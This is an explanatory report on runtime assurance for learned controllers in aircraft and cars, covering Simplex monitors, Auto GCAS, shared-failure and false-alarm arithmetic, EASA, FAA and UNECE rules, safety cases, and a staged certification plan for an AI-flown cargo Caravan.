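Runtime assurance avoids the need to prove anything about the complex controller. *GURU* (2026), which applies the idea to teams of AI agents, traces it to Simplex, a design from 2001. It has four parts:

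1. A complex controller, which may be learned, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would take the vehicle.
3. A switching rule allows the action only if the backup could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards.
4. If the rule rejects the action, a simple, verified backup takes control.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its sensors show 50 metres of clear road. The backup can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

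speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 400 ÷ 12 = 33 metres

The learned controller proposes to hold its speed for another half-second. That would use 10 metres and leave 40, which is enough to stop in, so the monitor allows it. Half a second later, the controller proposes the same thing. This would leave only 30 metres, which is too few, so the monitor rejects the proposal and brakes at once. The car stops with about 7 metres to spare.

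The monitor applies the rule regardless of why the controller would continue, and engineers can check the rule in an afternoon. But the rule prevents a collision only if the car can brake as hard as assumed and the sensors detect the obstacle. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it will reach the obstacle at about 45 km/h. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor won't trigger the brakes.

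The backup doesn't have to do everything the complex controller can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design and argues that controllers built on general-purpose models should not have unconstrained authority over anything critical to safety. The monitor checks only the actions the model proposes, so the model's size doesn't affect the check.

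### The system that saves fighter pilots

The best evidence for backups comes from aircraft with human pilots. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) finds the aircraft's position by GPS and compares its predicted path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, starting the recovery "at the last instant", according to AFRL. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

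Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and needs one second to level its wings. It loses 100 metres of height in that second. A 5 g pull-up then follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres and loses roughly another 135. The system must therefore start the recovery at least 235 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the position.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Counting a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, but some saves are hard to dispute. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a cockpit video of a save in which the pilot had passed out.

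Airliners have a simpler safeguard that warns the crew about terrain but leaves the recovery to them. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits it with reducing airline flights into terrain by 98 percent over two decades, though other improvements in the same period probably contributed. The warning helps only if the crew responds, and NBAA has been surveying pilots about why they do or don't comply with these alerts.

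Auto GCAS is evidence that a simple system can correct a complex controller that nobody can verify, in this case the pilot. Avoiding the ground suits this approach unusually well because the ground doesn't move and the system has a map of it. An equivalent system for avoiding pedestrians would have to detect them first.

### Tests on newer aircraft and learned controllers

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible backup on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that has also flown under AI control. Their backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The safe region is every state from which that turn would keep the aircraft within limits such as a minimum height or the edge of a permitted area.

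Instead of switching abruptly, the system blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The value of λ is close to 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, while the backup commands a roll away from it at 20. With λ at 0.75, the aircraft rolls away at 5 degrees per second.

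On five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits. The system passed all 14 tests, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The aircraft had responded less smoothly than in the simplified model used for the proof. The system also intervened quite far from the minimum height, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

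These flights show that the system can restrain a human pilot who is trying to misbehave, which is a demanding test. But an AI agent might produce sequences of commands that no pilot would. Engineers tested limits around an AI agent on the X-62A in April 2026. Singletary and colleagues also cite earlier work in which runtime assurance supervised a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft.

Sometimes engineers don't know enough about a vehicle to write an exact rule. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for test flights of aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. The researchers simulated many flights and used the results to decide when the monitor should warn the pilot. The method gives a statistical assurance instead of a proof, and that assurance depends on real flights resembling the simulated ones.

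A monitor that checks only the next few seconds can also miss dangers that build up slowly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors for cars focus on collisions and staying on the road, not on whether the car can still complete its trip. For an aircraft, this omission can be dangerous, because a series of individually safe detours may leave it without enough fuel to reach an airport.

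### When the backup fails too

Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, there will be an accident once every million hours. Now suppose that some of the controller's failures also blind the monitor, for example because both rely on a camera that is facing the sun. The chance that the monitor misses a mistake is then

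shared fraction + (1 − shared fraction) × 0.001

| Controller failures that also blind the monitor | Accidents per million hours | Hours per accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 91,000 |
| 5% | 51 | 19,600 |

If 5 percent of failures are shared, accidents are about 50 times as common as the simple multiplication gives. If all of them were fatal, the rate would be about nine times the 2024 US general aviation rate of 5.7 fatal accidents per million hours. Making the monitor 1,000 times better at catching the other failures would only reduce the rate from 51 to 50 accidents per million hours.

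If the controller makes one mistake every 1,000 hours, the monitor would have to catch all but one in 13,300 of them to match the airlines' rate of one fatal accident every 13.3 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience would require the monitor to catch about 40,000 mistakes without missing any. That would take 40 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. Adding a backup therefore makes the system safer but doesn't shorten the time needed to prove its safety from operating experience alone.

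Engineers can shorten the process by causing failures on purpose, such as covering a camera or feeding the controller false readings. They can also give the monitor different sensors and a different design. Auto GCAS benefits from this separation because a pilot's loss of consciousness does not affect GPS or a terrain map. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry also uses different designs as its established defence against shared software faults. Different designs can still fail in the same situations, as the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. Fog, for example, can impair both a camera and a laser scanner.

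### False alarms

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. One that checks the car ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the monitor will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If the controller fails once every 1,000 hours, that is about 36 false alarms for every real failure.

If one unnecessary stop in 10,000 causes a serious crash, false alarms will cause one every 280,000 hours. If the monitor and the controller fail independently, the mistakes the monitor misses will cause only one every million hours, so false alarms would be the larger danger. The monitor would still be worth having, because without it there would be an accident every 1,000 hours.

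Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait longer, but this leaves less room for error when the danger is real. Auto GCAS can wait until the last instant because the ground is mapped and doesn't move. A car's monitor has to allow for a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road. If it brakes whenever this is possible, the car will hardly be able to drive down a busy street.

### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

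Runtime assurance requires a backup action that is safe wherever the vehicle is. For a car, the backup is usually to stop. But stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane, and a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe.

For an aircraft, the right backup depends on the phase of flight. In cruise, the backup could hold the aircraft's height and heading for a while. On approach, it could climb away and try again if the engines work and there is enough fuel. In a small aircraft with an airport within reach, a system like Garmin's Autoland could take over from a learned controller.

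A failure can also put an aircraft outside the safe region without any mistake by the controller. Suppose a light aircraft's only engine stops just after takeoff, 500 feet above the ground. If the aircraft moves nine feet forward for every foot it descends, it can glide less than a mile. The runway may be too far behind to reach, and no stored map shows which nearby fields are safe to land in. The guarantee no longer applies, because it covered only states from which the backup could work. A learned vision system might be the only part able to pick out a clear field, and in that case the monitor would have nothing safer to switch to.

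## What should regulators require before people depend on such a system?

Regulators should require more evidence for systems whose failure could kill more people, and they should decide before each trial what result would end it. Current rules do this only in part. Aviation authorities approve a design before it carries passengers, but neither EASA nor the FAA has decided how to approve a learned controller that flies without a pilot. In the United States, a company can put driverless cars on the road without federal approval of their software, and the federal regulator acts if it later finds a defect.

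### How aviation turns severity into a failure rate

Aircraft designers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the company must develop any software involved. These are the usual figures for airliners:

| Severity | Example of the effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for the software |
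|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work, or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. EASA's guidance describes the number 100 as arbitrary.

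FAA guidance for small aircraft is more lenient. It allows one catastrophic failure per million flight hours in a light aircraft with a single piston engine, and one per 100 million in a single-engine turboprop as heavy as a Cessna Caravan. Stricter targets would make safety equipment too expensive for owners, who are in more danger from their own mistakes than from equipment failures.

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The same calculation doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Testing can't demonstrate such a low rate either, so regulators judge software by how its developers wrote and checked it. The objectives in the table come from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Meeting all 71 doesn't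 prove that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours, but software developed this way has a good service record.

The method also depends on designers classifying each failure correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight-control function activated when it should not have. Boeing had classified this failure as "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. A developer could make the same mistake with a learned controller by assuming that a remote pilot will always notice a problem in time.

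### Europe's proposed rules for AI

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says they respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover Levels 1 and 2, in which the AI assists people or works with them. The proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

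The rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

EASA bases its approach on "learning assurance", which adapts the checks on conventional software to a model that learns from data. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, a developer must show that the training data cover the operational design domain, test the model on separate data, and trace each version back to the data and training run that produced it. The developer must also give a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on those it has seen. Such a limit normally assumes the new inputs resemble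 the test data, so it would not hold on a snow-covered runway if all the test images showed bare ones.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept only models trained by supervised learning and frozen before use. It also ruled out learned components that need Level A or B assurance, which excludes most uses where an error could by itself destroy the aircraft.

EASA says its draft concept paper of June 2026 adds reinforcement learning to its guidance, along with "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The controllers that flew the X-62A in dogfights and beat champion drone pilots used reinforcement learning, so the draft is EASA's first guidance on controllers of that kind.

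mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two replacements for the watchful pilot. In one, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert. In the other, a separate automated system does the watching. The draft allows large language models under strict limits on how critical their task is, but it treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present. It also proposes letting new systems run in "shadow operations" to collect data from service.

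An EASA concept paper is guidance on what the agency may later require, so following it is not enough to get an aircraft approved. In its roadmap, EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024), while the FAA's roadmap gives no dates.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has no equivalent set of proposed rules. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules and records this in a document called an issue paper.

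Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, its operating limits and its test results, and the two agreed on how to show compliance. The company chose this function because a bad recommendation does little harm, since the pilot can ignore it. The software therefore needed only Level D assurance. The case shows that the FAA can assess a neural network under existing rules, but recommending an altitude is very far from flying the aircraft.

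The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It will start with learned AI. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that learning systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance".

This approach lets regulators learn from real applications before they write general rules, but the next developer can't be sure what the FAA will demand. A company that wants to sell in both markets may also have to prove the same thing twice, in different ways. In June 2026 the two agencies said their leaders would regularly review joint work on certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

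### The unfinished industry standard

A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a standard that both agencies might accept, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot on a draft drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

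The first edition will cover only supervised learning, frozen models and software up to Level C. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

The Level C limit may be less restrictive than it looks, because existing practice lets designers divide a catastrophic function between independent parts, one developed to Level A and the other to at least Level C. A learned controller could be the Level C part if a simple Level A backup could prevent every catastrophic error. Regulators would have to accept that the two parts don't fail together. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system.

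Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA is concerned that the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and its behaviour outside its intended domain. This concern is well founded, because many of the usual process checks reveal little about a neural network. But regulators should require evidence about the process as well as these measurements, because a low error rate means little if the developers chose unrepresentative test data.

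### What governments require of driverless cars

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Those standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, and none includes a test of how well automated software drives. Companies report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall. States add their own rules, and California requires separate permits for testing and for carrying the public. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced a bill to replace the state rules with a clearer federal framework.

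This system allowed Waymo to drive 271.3 million rider-only miles, which is much better evidence than any regulator could have had before the cars entered service. It also means the public encounters a new fault before the regulator does, as happened with the stopped school buses.

European authorities approve vehicles before sale. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving gives an indicative target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation, about a third of the US road death rate in 2025. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show from experience alone that its system meets the target, so regulators have to rely mostly on other evidence.

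Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use make the country's roads safer. A company takes legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government has planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

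UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that driverless vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety, credible tests, continuous monitoring and a data recorder in each vehicle. The draft global regulation sets no numerical threshold, according to Sidley's account. One of its requirements is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

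The approval regulation, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has no effect in a country until its government writes it into national rules, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't.

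Authorities could still judge the same car differently, because the rules leave open how to measure a competent driver. Britain proposed that each manufacturer explain its own method, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could compare the car with a model driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, or check it against a list of careful behaviours, such as keeping a safe gap.

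### Safety cases

Both sets of UN rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim in a robotaxi's safety case might be that the car always stops for a school bus with flashing red lights. The argument for this claim could have three parts, each needing its own evidence: the cameras recognise the bus, the planning software keeps the car stopped, and no remote agent can wrongly send the car on. The third part would have failed in the Austin incident of January 2026.

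UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the main American standard for the safety cases of automated vehicles. It lists hazards and topics that a safety case must address, and requires an independent assessment. It also requires developers to choose measurements that could prove their claims wrong after deployment, such as the number of school-bus violations per 1,000 encounters. UL 4600 sets no limit on acceptable risk, and US law does not require companies to follow it.

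A safety case can fail if its writers are already convinced that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its writers had missed dangers they could have found, because almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe. That assumption had seemed reasonable because the Nimrod had been in service for 30 years.

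A regulator should therefore have reviewers who don't work for the developer and whose job is to look for flaws in the argument. These reviewers also need the raw data. EASA suggests that authorities ask themselves which documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts require independent assessment.

### How much safer must the machine be?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. Across hundreds of modelled futures, they compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over the long term, early release never led to many more deaths, and in some futures waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release saved lives at once, and the cars also improved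 faster because more of them were on the road.

Introducing slightly safer cars early could save lives, but it could lead to more deaths overall if their crashes delayed much safer cars. If cars that are 10 percent safer did a fifth of all US driving, they would save about 730 lives a year at the 2025 death rate, or 3,700 over five years. But suppose a series of crashes by these early cars turned the public against them and delayed a later generation by two years. If those later cars would have been 80 percent safer and done half of all driving, the delay would lead to about 29,000 additional deaths, eight times the number of lives the early cars saved.

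A 10 percent improvement is also too small to confirm in advance. Even a 20 percent reduction in deaths takes about 11 billion miles of driving to detect reliably, so a regulator following the early-release policy would have to rely on estimates. If those estimates were slightly too optimistic, the regulator would approve cars more dangerous than human drivers.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to using an average at all. In court, 20 years of careful driving does not excuse a driver who then runs over a pedestrian in a crosswalk. They argue that a computer driver should owe the same duty of care as a human one, so that its manufacturer is liable whenever it drives in a way that would be negligent for a person. On this view, a car that drives past stopped school buses has an unacceptable fault even if it crashes half as often as people do.

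An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and automated cars kill 40 of each. Total deaths fall by 20 percent, but pedestrian deaths double, and pedestrians get none of the convenience. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that automated driving should cause less harm overall than human driving, and that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

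Waymo's record doesn't show such a shift so far. Injury crashes involving pedestrians have fallen by 93 percent, more than injury crashes overall. Kalra and Groves could also reply that requiring cars never to drive negligently would keep out cars that save lives, since even careful people sometimes make careless mistakes.

These positions can be combined. The average shows whether a technology does more good than harm, while a duty of care gives its maker a reason to fix specific faults, even rare ones. Britain's two conditions include both ideas. A regulator could let a fleet with a good average keep operating, set a deadline for fixing each type of negligent behaviour, and restrict the fleet if the company misses one. It should also check injury rates separately for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers.

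The public may want a larger margin than Kalra and Groves propose. In a Chinese survey published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues found that respondents wanted automated cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's injury record meets that standard on city streets.

Aviation regulators have traditionally judged a new system by what happens when it fails, giving no credit for lives it might save. EASA's 2026 draft would change this slightly. According to mefby, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This would help a system that warns pilots about terrain, but not a learned controller that replaced them, because the controller's failure could be catastrophic.

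### The position of pilots' unions

Pilots' unions want at least two pilots at the controls of every airliner. In 2023 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the European Cockpit Association and their international federation began a joint campaign against smaller crews. They argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes, share the work in an emergency, and protect passengers if one pilot falls ill. They add that a remote pilot depends on a radio link that can fail or be attacked.

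The unions apply this to freight as well. In 2018 a bill in the US Congress included a research programme on cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with support from remote pilots and computers. ALPA campaigned against the programme, arguing that freighters use the same airspace and fly over the same houses as passenger jets. Congress removed it from the bill.

EASA's 2025 study of flights with one pilot at the controls supports the unions' case against smaller crews in present cockpits. The unions' members would lose jobs if crews shrank, but airlines and manufacturers also have money at stake, so regulators should judge each side by its evidence. ALPA's stronger claim, that technology can never substitute for pilots, is harder to defend. It rules out contrary evidence in advance, and opposition to research makes that evidence harder to obtain.

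US rules require two pilots on airliners, but many Cessna Caravans carry freight with only one. Automating such a flight would remove its only pilot, the person who can notice what the sensors miss.

### A staged test for an AI-flown cargo aircraft

Suppose a company wants to use a learned controller to fly freight between small airports in Caravans, with a remote pilot supervising. Freight is a sensible place to start because a crash would kill no passengers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's roadmap lists cargo flights among the lower-risk settings for early experience with AI. No regulator has adopted the whole sequence below, and its thresholds are illustrative.

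| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What stops the trial | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined domain and safety case | Outside reviewers find a tested response to every hazard they can identify | An identified hazard with no safe response | Defined limits and safety assessments are existing practice; an adversarial outside review is a proposal |
| Silent running beside human pilots | 100,000 landings with no dangerous command | One dangerous command that the backup would not have blocked | Proposal; EASA's draft includes shadow operations |
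| Safety pilot aboard | 3,000 hours with no necessary takeover, and success in simulated emergencies | Any takeover that prevented an accident | Existing practice, except for the thresholds |
| Nobody aboard, over empty land | 300,000 hours without a crash | Any crash, or any flight outside the permitted area | Small demonstrations are existing practice; testing on this scale is a proposal |
| Wider use | A crash rate low enough for the number of people below | A dangerous fault that the fleet shares, or a rise in serious incidents | Monitoring and grounding are existing practice; expansion by population is a proposal for aircraft this large |

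The domain should specify the airports, weather, weight, daylight and amount of other traffic, and limit how many aircraft each remote pilot supervises. Without a limit on supervision, a storm could produce more requests than the pilots can answer, as the San Francisco power cut did for Waymo. The safety case would have to cover an engine failure at every point on each route, including where the aircraft would come down.

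In silent running, the controller receives the same sensor readings as the pilot and records what it would do, but its commands aren't sent to the aircraft. If 100 Caravans each landed 1,000 times a year, the test could cover 100,000 landings in a year. If the controller never proposed a dangerous command, the 3/n rule would put the true rate of such commands below three in 100,000 landings. Where the pilot and the controller disagreed, experts would judge the two choices without knowing which was the pilot's, because the pilot might be wrong. This stage costs little and adds almost no risk, but because it is open-loop, it can't show whether the controller would recover from its own mistakes.

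After each takeover by the safety pilot, engineers should simulate what would have happened without it. If the takeover prevented an accident, they should fix the fault and restart the count of flight hours. After 3,000 hours without such a takeover, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that the controller needs one less than once every 1,000 hours. Bored safety pilots miss things, so the company should rotate them often and let them report problems confidentially. It should also stage failures that rarely occur by themselves, such as a blocked camera or a lost satellite signal.

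A controller that crashed once every 1,000 hours would be about 175 times as dangerous as the average general aviation pilot, so it should next fly where there is almost nobody to hit. The danger to people below is

deaths per hour = crashes per hour × area of the crash × people per unit of area

Suppose a crashing Caravan sweeps an area 16 metres wide and 125 metres long, or 0.002 square kilometres. Over land with one person per two square kilometres, it would hit 0.001 people on average. At one crash per 1,000 hours, that is one death per million flight hours, which is the target in SORA, a method many regulators use to assess drone flights. This estimate ignores buildings, which shelter people, and fires, which can spread. It also ignores collisions with other aircraft, so these flights should begin in airspace closed to other aircraft.

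A controller that crashed every 1,000 hours would probably crash early in this stage. The company should ground its whole fleet after any crash until investigators find the cause, because every aircraft could have the same fault. A single crash would also raise the total hours needed to support the same conclusion from 300,000 to about 474,000.

After the 100 aircraft had flown 300,000 hours without a crash, which would take about three years, the company could be 95 percent confident that they crash less than once per 100,000 hours. By the same formula, that rate would justify flights over farmland with up to 50 people per square kilometre. Flights over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre would require a rate of no more than one crash per 4 million hours. Showing that from experience would take 12 million hours without a crash, or 120 years for this fleet. Early routes would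 therefore have to avoid towns, especially during takeoff and landing, when crashes are most likely. To fly over towns sooner, the company would need other strong evidence, such as verification that a backup can always steer the aircraft towards open ground.

Each software update should go through silent running again, then be released to a few aircraft before the rest. Aviation authorities already require developers to analyse the effects of a change and repeat the affected checks. It is hard to tell which checks are unaffected when a network is retrained, so the company should repeat nearly all of them.

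Carrying passengers would require a separate approval. Even 300,000 hours without a crash would not rule out a rate of 10 crashes per million hours, nearly twice the fatal accident rate of general aviation.
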